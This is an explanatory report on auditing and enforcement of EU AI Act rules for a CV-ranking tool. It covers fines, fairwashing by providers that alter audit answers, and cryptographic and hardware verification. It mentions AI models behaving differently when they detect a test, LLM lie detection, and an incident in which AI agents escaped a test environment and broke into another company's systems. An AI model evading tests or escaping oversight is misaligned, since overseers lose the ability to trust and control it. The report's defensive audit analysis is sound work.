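A provider that cares only about money will evade the rules if the expected fine is smaller than the saving. If P is the chance of detection, F the fine and S the saving, evasion pays when:

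P × F < S

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* puts the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower amount applies. The July amendment extended this concession to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees.

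Suppose evasion saves €200,000. This is realistic for a company without a quality management system, since *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) estimates that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000.

| Provider | Turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €4 million | €120,000 | The fine can't deter, even at 100% |
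| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | 6.7% |
| Large company | €2 billion | €60 million | 0.3% |

Before the amendment, the mid-cap's maximum fine was €15 million, and a 1.3% chance of detection would have been enough to deter it. Authorities now have to catch such companies five times as often for the same deterrence. The small firm's fines would total only €160,000, even with the maximum fine for misleading an authority included.

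Authorities rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds are higher. Late discovery also weakens deterrence, because the AI Office cannot impose fines for the systems it supervises more than five years after an infringement ends. However, the Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs an investigation. For the large company in the table, the maximum is about €274,000 a day.

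For small providers, the threat of withdrawal matters much more than the fine. If an authority orders the small firm to withdraw its tool and the firm loses €1 million in profit, its total loss, including the fine, is €1.12 million, and a detection rate of 18% is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

### The cost to honest providers

Most providers probably don't calculate like this. Employers may refuse to buy a ranking tool without proper documentation, and large customers often write compliance into their contracts. A scandal can ruin a company that depends on its customers' trust. Managers may also want to obey the law. If so, stricter checks mainly burden providers who would have complied anyway. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July amendment changed little except the dates.

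Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers are dishonest, and a compulsory third-party assessment costs each provider €20,000 and catches 30 of the 50. The providers pay €20 million in total, of which honest providers pay €19 million, and the cost per dishonest provider caught is about €670,000. If an authority instead investigates 100 providers at €20,000 each, and good tips lead it to 20 dishonest ones, the cost per dishonest provider caught is €100,000.

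This is a good argument against assessing everyone in the same way, but a weaker one against checking at all. Customers can punish a provider through its reputation or contracts only for what they find out, and Volkswagen cheated despite having a very valuable reputation to lose. Liability has gaps too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software but requires the victim to prove a defect, damage and causation. It compensates injury and damage to property or data, so it won't help an applicant who is denied a job because of a biased ranking. That applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer. In October 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made evidence easier to obtain.

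Good tips are also scarce, as New York's two complaints suggest, so an authority needs some random inspections. If it inspects 10% of providers each year, the chance of inspection is high enough to deter the mid-cap and the large company in the example. Over two years the chance rises to 19%, just enough to deter the small firm that fears losing its product. The chance of inspection equals the chance of detection only if inspectors recognise the evasion when they visit, which TÜV Rheinland failed to do eight times.

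## Can an auditor trust the answers a deployed system gives?

To check whether a CV-ranking tool treats men and women equally, an inspector will probably send it some CVs and compare the scores. If the provider can tell that these CVs come from an inspector, it can return different scores from those an employer would get. Even a careful calculation of the gap between men's and women's scores would then show only how the tool answered the inspector, not how it scores CVs for employers.

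### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access sees only the tool's answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish this from four other kinds of access. For the ranking tool, they would allow roughly the following:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Scores for the CVs they submit | The gap between groups on those CVs, and any failures they happen to find |
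| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as probabilities | How close a rejected applicant came to the shortlist |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis, without copying the model | Nearly everything white-box access allows |
| White-box | The model itself, including its parameters | Which parts of a CV drive the score, and where the model is easiest to mislead |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and internal test results | How the provider built and tested the tool |

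White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor with the model's parameters can calculate how a small change to any part of a CV would affect the score, whereas a black-box auditor has to test changes one at a time.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for differences, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, but these methods are still imperfect and a better classifier might succeed.

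Providers worry that wider access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface or work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality agreements, which are routine in financial auditing, would reduce the risk further. But nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface flexible enough for auditors and safe enough for providers. Google argued against direct access to source code in 2021, telling EU legislators that there would always be better methods, such as testing inputs and outputs.

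Even white-box access doesn't show that the auditor is examining the deployed model. A provider could give the auditor a fair model and deploy a different one, unless something like an attestation from secure hardware shows that the two are the same.

### Meta's Ad Library and the Japanese regulators

A company that knows where an auditor will look can prepare without changing any answers. A Reuters investigation of 31 December 2025, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes such a case using internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

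In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms, including some with fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It also realised that the regulators were judging its efforts by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms.

According to the documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such advertisements "not findable" for authorities and reporters who searched for them. After a few months, a week of searching turned up fewer than 100, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce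 the verification rules.

Meta's spokesperson denied that this was misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms and not just from the library. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions protected people who would otherwise have seen those advertisements, but the regulators were using their searches to judge how common scams were overall. If a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the company deletes the 500 that contain the regulators' keywords, the regulators find nothing, although 95% of the scams remain.

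According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance publication that carried the same report, Meta's staff then compiled a list of keywords for each country that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". An authority that tests every ranking tool with the same 400 CVs would have a similar problem, because providers could correct their tools for only those CVs. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if their provider didn't intend this.

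### How few altered answers can hide a gap

A provider that does alter its answers may not have to alter many. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the minimum for the demographic parity gap. If the tool would otherwise fail, the number of altered answers m must satisfy:

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up

Here d is the true gap among the people in the audit, ε is the largest gap the auditor accepts, and n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. The formula holds because one altered answer changes the selection rate of only one group. In an audit with 200 men and 200 women, each altered answer changes that group's rate by half a percentage point, so a provider needs to alter only two of the 400 answers to hide one percentage point of the gap.

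An audit is less reliable when one group is much smaller than the other. If an auditor tests a system with 400 CVs and only 40 are from women, one answer can change the women's selection rate by 2.5 percentage points. The auditor should therefore test equal numbers from each group, even if few women apply for the job.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because sampling error in an audit of this size is far larger than one point even when the provider answers honestly. Hiding such a small gap helps only a provider whose measured result is just above the limit, though that provider could pass with very little dishonesty.

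To catch altered answers, the auditor can include check queries, which are cases where they already know how the tool answers ordinary users. They might have submitted the same CV earlier through an employer's normal application form, for example. If the answer in the audit is different, the provider has some explaining to do. The probability of catching at least one altered answer is:

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

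- **n** is the total number of queries in the audit.
- **m** is the number of answers that the provider alters.
- **k** is the number of check queries.
- **q** is the probability that the provider can't tell a check query from the rest.

The fraction m/n is the chance that an altered answer falls on a particular check query. Multiplying it by q accounts for check queries that the provider recognises and answers honestly. The bracket is the chance that one check query reveals nothing, and its k-th power is the chance that all k reveal nothing.

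With 200 people in each group and 50 check queries that the provider never recognises (q = 1), the two formulas give:

| Points to hide | Altered answers needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 6 | 53% |
| 8 | 16 | 87% |
| 20 | 40 | Over 99% |

A provider can easily hide small gaps but not large ones. The chance of catching two altered answers drops from 22% to 18% if the provider recognises one check query in five, and to zero if it recognises them all.

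Adding more check queries improves detection only slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of two altered answers among 400, an auditor would need to know the tool's real answers to about 310 of the queries in advance. With that many known answers, the auditor could almost measure the gap without the provider.

### When the provider knows what the auditor expects

Auditors often don't know the tool's real answers, but they may know what reasonable answers would look like. They could take a set of CVs with known hiring outcomes and become suspicious if too many of the tool's answers differ from those outcomes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this check never works if the provider knows the auditor's reference data and how they are used.

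The auditor accepts any set of answers that is both fair and plausible. At least one such set must exist, because otherwise the auditor would reject every possible set of answers and wouldn't need an audit. A provider that knows both tests can find such a set and return it. Its answers then look fair and honest, regardless of how the tool treats real customers.

The theorem assumes that the provider sees all the queries before it answers any. This is the worst case for an auditor, but it is realistic when the auditor announces an inspection and sends a file of test cases.

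Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore recommend private reference data. The auditor collects labelled cases, keeps the labels secret, and accuses the provider if its answers disagree with too many of the labels. The threshold is hard to set because honest models also make mistakes, disagreeing with the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases in the team's experiments. The auditor has to tolerate that much disagreement from every provider, so a dishonest one can manipulate some answers without being accused.

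In experiments, simulated providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups by applying ordinary bias-removal techniques only to the answers the auditor saw. The experiments used American census data, from which models predicted whether someone had a job, and photographs of celebrities, from which models predicted features such as a smile.

More reference data solved the problem in only one of four settings. In smile detection, the unfairness a provider could hide approached zero as the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases. Honest models perform similarly on this easy task, so the auditor could set a strict limit on disagreement. In the other three settings, a provider could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 cases. Hiring is probably more like those three, because experienced recruiters often disagree about the same applicant.

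The method detects manipulation because suspiciously equal answers differ from reference data that contain a gap. If the reference data contain no gap, the chance of detection in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' model is zero. A provider that has honestly removed the bias from its tool could also come under suspicion because the tool's answers differ from biased hiring records. The model rules out such false alarms by assuming that an honest tool always stays within the auditor's tolerance, but a real auditor can't rely on that assumption.

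Private data are also expensive. Someone has to collect the CVs, obtain reliable labels and keep them away from providers. After one audit, the provider has seen the CVs and could find out or guess the labels, so the auditor can't safely use the same set again.

### Comparing the audit with what users see

An auditor can look for the answers that real users received instead of asking which answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, argue that this second source is essential. An auditor who sees only an interface that the provider controls is testing that interface rather than the product, and cannot detect any alteration that meets the fairness threshold, however many queries they send.

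During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public app. Nobody would have noticed them without comparing the two. A discrepancy can have an innocent cause, such as a software fault, but it still shows that the official data are unreliable.

If the two sources should match exactly, one discrepancy is enough to raise the alarm. Often they don't match exactly. An audit interface might ask for an applicant's sex, for instance, while the public application form contains only a first name. The auditor then has to guess the sex from the name, and some guesses will be wrong. If p is the accuracy of this matching and γ is the share of answers that the provider alters, the chance that a compared pair disagrees is:

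- **Honest provider:** 1 − p
- **Dishonest provider:** γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The second formula adds the number of altered answers that the auditor matches correctly to the number of unaltered answers it matches wrongly. The auditor counts the disagreements and accuses the provider only if there are more than matching errors alone would plausibly produce.

To test this, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes. It gave women a positive prediction only 24% as often as men, below the 80% legal benchmark they used. The simulated provider then changed 32% of the women's negative predictions to positive ones, which was enough to pass an ordinary audit. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries to compare answers, guessed sex from French first names with 94.2% accuracy, and reportedly detected the changes 70% of the time. With around 340 comparisons, it detected them every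 time but had fewer queries left to measure the gap between women and men.

The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. With these values, an honest provider would produce about 7 disagreements in 127 comparisons and a dishonest one about 43, so the auditor should almost always be able to tell them apart. The experiment supports the general idea, but an authority shouldn't use its figures to plan a budget.

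The auditor must also estimate the matching accuracy without the provider's help. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a provider able to influence this estimate can make its alterations look like ordinary matching errors. The auditor should use a census or another independent source.

For the ranking tool, the employer may be the best second source. Its logs may contain the rankings of real applicants, so an auditor could submit the same CVs through the provider's audit interface and compare the results. The logs must record the scores and also the tool's version, because an honest provider may have retrained it since. Without such logs, the auditor could apply for jobs under test identities, but rejected applicants rarely see their scores, and the method fails if the provider recognises the identities.

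A comparison can show that a tool discriminates, in which case the tool needs correcting even if the provider admits the problem. It can also show that the provider concealed the discrimination from an authority, which may then be able to fine the provider for supplying misleading information.

### Hiding the queries

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol, R²esPIR, in which the provider answers without knowing which answers the auditor will read. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without its owner learning which one.

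For the ranking tool, the audit would go as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of CVs, say 2,000, that represents the tool's applicants.
2. The provider runs the tool on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table.
3. The provider sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
4. The auditor picks 400 CVs at random and sends encrypted requests for their answers.
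5. The provider's computer processes each request using the whole table, without learning which entry the auditor wants.
6. The auditor decrypts the answers, compares the check queries with the known results and calculates the gap.

The provider has to process five times as many CVs as in an ordinary audit, but it doesn't need to change its model or reveal more answers. Each retrieval request takes about a millisecond with a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and less than four seconds with a table of 8 gibibytes.

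A dishonest provider can no longer adjust the 400 answers that count. It has to alter answers throughout the table and hope that the auditor's random selection looks fair. Godinot and colleagues calculate that it will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it alters this many:

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min

Here d is the gap in the whole table, N_min is the size of the smaller group in the table, and n_min is that group's size in the auditor's selection. The square root is a safety margin, because a selection can look less fair than the table it comes from. A cautious provider therefore has to remove more of the gap than the limit requires.

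Suppose the tool has a gap of 8 points, the limit is 5, and half of the CVs come from women. In an ordinary audit, the provider needs to alter 6 of 400 answers, or 1.5%, to bring the gap down to 5 points. With hidden queries, it would need to alter 30 of 2,000, also 1.5%, to bring the gap in the table down to 5 points, but it would then pass only about half the time, depending on which CVs the auditor selected. To be safer, it could remove the whole gap by altering 80 answers, or 4%, but this would raise the chance of detection with 50 unrecognised check queries from 53% to 87%.

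Even then, it would fail about one audit in five by chance. An honest provider whose tool had no gap would fail about as often, because 400 CVs are too few to enforce a 5-point limit reliably.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on real data. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap and recognised one check query in five. With 50 check queries, the chances of detection in four of their seven settings were:

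| Data | Groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Sex | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults | Sex | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is real but depends on how cautious the provider is. In all seven settings, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so no number of alterations could reach the intended chance of passing. The calculations therefore assumed that the provider would remove the entire gap from the table, rather than half of it as in an ordinary audit, which is why the probabilities for hidden queries are often about twice as high. The formula also gives a number of alterations sufficient for passing, not the minimum, so a provider willing to risk failure could alter fewer answers and be harder to catch.

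The last row of the table shows the effect of unbalanced groups. The smaller language group made up 8% of the cases and the gap was under one percentage point, so a few altered answers were enough to hide half of it. A larger or more balanced selection would make the gap harder to hide. Godinot and colleagues also suggest asking the provider to answer for the smallest group first, but they haven't worked out how to do this without revealing the auditor's plans.

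Hidden queries do not prove which model produced the table, so a provider could fill it using a fairer model than the one it sells. Only the check queries would reveal this. The CVs must also represent the tool's real applicants, or a fair result on the table may be weak evidence of how the tool treats anyone else. In principle, the auditor could avoid agreeing on a set of CVs by sending encrypted ones, which the provider would process without reading. This takes far more computing power and often requires changes to the model.

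### How much access, data and computing power?

Auditors usually ask for deeper access to the model, but more queries or faster computers might work as well. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each task, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many examples it had, and how large it was.

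In the first task, the networks estimated the difference between two groups in the average answer of each of 1,650 small models. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the network was large enough. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Because the difference is calculated from the model's answers, an auditor with enough answers gains little from the internals. For this task at least, Google's argument for testing inputs and outputs was largely right.

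The second task was to detect manipulation, in which the dishonest developer responded to a query with the model's answer to a different input. The networks had to give manipulated answers a higher suspicion score than honest ones, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. With access only to yes-or-no answers, they did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the exact score behind each answer raised their success rate by 8 percentage points on average, the model's last internal layer added another 6, and its first internal layer added 5. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little further.

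The result means that an auditor who gets a single yes-or-no answer cannot tell whether it belongs to the CV they submitted. These networks had no check queries or second source, so the result leaves open whether a black-box auditor who used them could catch a dishonest provider.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Networks with access to one internal layer, trained on 100 conversations, ranked lies above honest replies 92% of the time. Networks without that access reached only 90%, even when trained on 3,000 conversations. Networks with access to the layer reached 98% when trained on 3,000 conversations, and access to more layers hardly helped.

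But the networks had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With full access and all the data, they scored 99% on that kind but averaged only 67% on kinds they hadn't seen in training. For some of these, more access or more data made the results worse. An auditor can't list every way a system might deceive, so the 67% is probably a better guide to how the networks would perform in practice.

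Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify the data and computing power for each type of audit, as well as the access. If a provider refuses to reveal its model's internals, it could offer more queries instead, provided that the auditor is measuring something for which queries are a good substitute.

Auditors sometimes get much less access than these experiments assume. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated the incident for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

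The AI Act lets a notified body obtain a model's parameters only as a last resort. The experiments suggest this is sensible when the body wants to measure a gap between groups. But if it suspects the provider's answers are false and has no independent answers to compare them with, more black-box queries may yield no information, which would be a good reason to request the parameters early. The evidence for this comes from models with only five input values, though, and nobody has repeated the manipulation test on a system as complex as a commercial ranking tool.

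## Can records, inspections and cryptographic proofs make past development checkable?

An auditor who obtains the ranking tool's parameters still can't see how the provider made it. Suppose the provider releases the tool in March 2028 and an authority investigates in 2031. The provider will have held the evidence about the tool's development for three years. The law requires the provider to keep some of that evidence and hand it over, and cryptographic methods can show whether anyone has altered it.

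### What the provider must keep

The technical documentation is the most useful record for reconstructing development. A provider must keep it for ten years under the rule reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. The European Commission's edition of Annex IV requires *all* test reports and test logs, so a provider that runs 20 bias tests and files only the most flattering report breaks the rule, even if that report is accurate. The provider must also state what computing resources it used for training and testing. An inspector who finds bills for 20 training runs but a description of only one can ask about the other 19.

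The date on a report is only what an engineer typed, and the provider can delete the training data and keep just a description of it.

Some systems will have no file because their providers released them before the high-risk rules applied. If such a system is meant for public authorities, the European Parliament and Council require compliance by August 2030. Its provider would have to document development work that it had no duty to record at the time, and would probably write some of the file from memory.

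### What authorities can demand

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to a provider's documents and data sets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, this can include remote access through a programming interface. An authority can request source code only as a last resort and must give reasons. It may well have good reasons if it is investigating how the provider cleaned its data, because a written summary can leave out a step that the cleaning program contains.

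The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 also lets authorities inspect premises unannounced, buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use these powers remotely where appropriate. An authority could buy the ranking tool through an ordinary-looking company and test it without the provider knowing, which would make it harder for the provider to prepare special answers for the test.

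None of this helps with data that no longer exist. The Act doesn't say how long providers must keep their data sets, but the AI Office has a partial remedy. It can order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. It can also copy records on the company's premises, seal rooms, question staff and appoint outside auditors. However, these powers cover only systems in the Office's remit, such as those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. A retention order also can't recover data that the provider deleted before the order was issued.

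A separate duty to cooperate, set out in Springlex's *Article 21 Cooperation with competent authorities* (2024), requires providers to supply everything "necessary to demonstrate the conformity" of the system. This wording leaves a loophole, because a provider could argue that 19 unfavorable tests don't demonstrate conformity and so needn't be supplied. An authority that wants those results should instead request all test reports under Article 74.

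These powers took effect before the duties they will enforce. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, over a year before the first high-risk requirements apply. More detailed rules on technical access and independent experts have been in force since 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rules concern general-purpose models, so the Commission could use them to examine the language model on which the ranking tool is built, but not the tool itself.

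### Employees who know what happened

An engineer who deleted 19 test reports on a manager's orders can give an authority information that no remaining file contains. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it protects employees, contractors, suppliers and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. If the provider then dismisses the engineer, it has to prove that the dismissal was unrelated to the report. The engineer may also disclose trade secrets if this is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest.

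The engineer can go straight to a national authority without reporting internally first. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also accepts reports, but only about providers of general-purpose models and systems in the AI Office's remit. It lets people submit documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that users should learn within 14 working days whether the Office can handle their case. Someone at a small firm that builds on another company's model would normally have to use a national channel. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, expected some member states to be late in adapting their channels.

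Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but it is unreliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that its success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If one founder wrote the code, chose the data and deleted the tests, there may be nobody else who could report it. Even if an engineer comes forward in 2031, it may be one person's word against another's unless some document from 2028 is beyond dispute.

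### Fingerprints of data sets

A cryptographic fingerprint can put a data set beyond dispute in one respect. For the ranking tool, the procedure would be:

1. The provider fixes the final training file, with 10,000 CVs and their labels.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number h of 256 bits. Changing one letter in one CV produces a completely different number.
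3. Before release, it lodges h with an authority or a time-stamping service, and keeps the file.
4. In 2031, the authority obtains the file, calculates the number again and compares it with h.

If the fingerprints match, the file is the same one. Finding another file with a given fingerprint would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by trial and error. A provider that tried to create two matching files in advance, one to use and one to show, would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Since somebody might find a weakness in a hash function within ten years, the provider could lodge fingerprints from two different functions.

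An ordinary computer can process the file in seconds. Under EU law, the date on a qualified electronic time stamp is already presumed correct and the stamped data unaltered. Annex IV doesn't require such a stamp, so a provider can comply with the Act without time-stamping its data set.

Suppose the fingerprints match, and experts examining the file for the authority find that 5% of the labels are wrong and only 2,000 of the 10,000 CVs come from women. The match makes their examination more informative, because the provider can't have corrected labels or added women's CVs before handing over the file. But a flawless data set would match equally well, so the match alone doesn't show that the labels were right, that the people were representative or that the provider obtained the CVs lawfully.

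A fingerprint also shows only that a file existed *by* a certain date. If the provider lodges a test plan with a threshold of 85% on 1 March, it may have chosen that threshold after running the test in February and scoring 87%. To prevent this, the authority could wait until the provider has lodged fingerprints of the model, the plan and a large pool of test cases, and then supply a random number that determines which cases to use. The provider couldn't have run that exact test beforehand, and couldn't justify running it 20 times with different samples.

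A provider could also misuse the register by filing fingerprints of 20 data sets and later producing whichever data set looks best. The register should therefore accept only one fingerprint per version of the tool, or at least show the authority all 20.

Deleting sensitive data also causes a problem, because the file then no longer matches its original fingerprint. The provider can avoid this with a hash tree, made by fingerprinting each record and combining the fingerprints in pairs, repeatedly, until one remains. If the provider later deletes a record but keeps its fingerprint, the authority can still verify all the others. The provider can also show that a particular CV was in the file by revealing only that CV and about 14 fingerprints. Each record should include a secret random number so that nobody can guess a deleted entry and test the guess against its fingerprint.

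### Secure hardware

The provider may have submitted one file and trained the model on another. Tests on the finished model can't reliably identify its training data, so the authority needs some other way to link the submitted file to the model.

Secure hardware can provide this link. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, describe chips with protected areas that keep code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement about the code running in the protected area, and an outsider checks the signature before trusting the result. Training the ranking tool in such an area could work like this:

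1. The chip takes a fingerprint of the training program as it loads.
2. The program takes a fingerprint of the data set and trains the model.
3. It takes a fingerprint of the finished model.
4. The chip signs all three fingerprints with a key that only it holds, and the manufacturer vouches for the key.

If the data fingerprint matches the one in the register, the authority knows which file the program used. The statement should also cover the model that training started from. Otherwise, the provider could start from a model that had already learned from 2,000 stolen CVs and truthfully attest that it added only lawful ones.

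The same method can show which model is in use. An auditor sends the ranking tool a CV and a fresh random number, and the chip signs the score, the random number and the model's fingerprint. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signed statement. In hidden-query audits, a provider can answer from a fairer model than the one it sells, and this method would address that weakness.

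Attestation is meant to work even if someone controls the machine's other software, as a dishonest cloud operator might, but it is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines by attaching a device to the memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. With such a key, a provider could sign statements about training runs that never took place. An authority should therefore give more weight to attestations from a data centre that the provider doesn't own.

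The protected area may also cover only part of the system. Forough and colleagues warn that it can exclude stored data and connections to outside tools. If the ranking tool's employee profiles are stored outside it, someone can change the rankings by editing the profiles, and the chip will still correctly attest the same model. An auditor also has to know what the attested program does, because a program that subtracts five points from every applicant over 55 would still have a valid fingerprint.

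*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that secure hardware slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models almost not at all. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations already used secure hardware in production and another 57% were testing it. However, these organisations mainly want to protect their data, and would need additional software and procedures to produce evidence for an auditor.

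### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a computation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. The provider first publishes commitments to its data set D and model M, which are fingerprints that include a secret random number. It then proves a statement such as:

M = Train(D, r)

Here Train is the agreed training program and r stands for the random numbers it uses. The proof shows that the committed model results from running this program on the committed data. A second proof can concern a test. If T is a committed set of test CVs, the provider can prove that:

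gap(M, T) ≤ 5 percentage points

The reader learns nothing about the model or the CVs except that the tool passed. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) built a system that combines both kinds of proof for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. It can also be used to prove facts about the data set, so the provider of the ranking tool could prove that 20% of the records are labelled "female" without showing anyone a CV.

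Unlike attestation, a cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chip. Even a provider that controls all the hardware can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, provided that the cryptography is sound and its software has no errors. But if the provider chooses r, it can train the tool 100 times with different values, commit only to the version that happens to pass, and still have a valid proof. An outsider should therefore choose r.

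Proofs of training are very slow to generate. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports 15 minutes of proving time per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, at 16 examples per step. At that speed, one pass through 10,000 CVs would take 625 steps, or six and a half days, and ten passes would take over two months. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, however long the training had been.

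Proofs about a finished model's answers take less computation, and the amount needed has fallen quickly. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues reported less than 25 seconds for the much smaller GPT-2. At those speeds, proving the results of a test on 400 CVs would take under 100 hours with the large model and under three hours with the small one.

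An authority with a right to the data may not need a zero-knowledge proof. It can retrain the tool with the 10,000 CVs and the training program, which takes little compute for a small model. The new parameters may differ slightly because chips round numbers differently, so the authority should compare the two versions' scores rather than their fingerprints. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful to employers, rejected applicants and journalists, who have no right to see the data.

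### What a valid proof leaves open

The three methods protect against different kinds of dishonesty:

| Method | What it establishes | Whom it guards against | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The file is the one that the provider lodged | A provider that edits its records later | The provider trained on a different file |
| Attestation | Which program ran, on which data, and which model resulted | Anyone who controls the machine's other software | Someone extracts the chip's key, or alters results outside the protected area |
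| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model or test result follows from the committed data | A provider that controls its own hardware | The provider uses a different model for customers |

Fingerprints, attestations and proofs bind a provider to what it declared, but they don't show that what it declared was good. A provider that never examined its data for bias can produce the same ones as a provider that did. A signed record of the examination would at least commit the provider to a specific account of what it did, but someone would still have to read the record and decide whether the work was adequate.

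Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction between verifying a technical rule and deciding whether the rule achieves its purpose. Their paper concerns international agreements on AI projects that use thousands of chips, but another of its distinctions also applies directly to a recruitment tool. Verifying that declared activity follows the rules is a separate task from verifying that there is no undeclared activity. If an employer received 5,000 applications and the attested server signed only 3,100 rankings, the other 1,900 applications were handled outside that server. An auditor can discover this by comparing the two totals, without understanding the cryptography.

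### Automated inspection

Marino and Lane want software to check compliance continuously. In their plan, an "Inspector" receives information about the AI system and looks for breaches of the law. If it finds one, a "Mechanic" tries to repair the system, for example by filtering a data set or retraining a model, and the Inspector checks again. They argue that people can't keep up with systems that contain dozens of models and change constantly.

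The Inspector's input has to be comprehensive, up to date and attestable. Attestable means that somebody can verify information from untrusted sources, sometimes without seeing the underlying data. For example, a provider that buys CVs from a broker might need proof of what the file contains before the broker will reveal it. Researchers haven't solved this problem yet, but Marino and Lane point to several approaches, including secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

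In a conformity assessment, the provider itself may be the untrusted source. If the provider runs the Inspector on a false risk file, the software will approve it. Marino and Lane mention that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector instead, but an outsider might receive less information and give less precise diagnoses.

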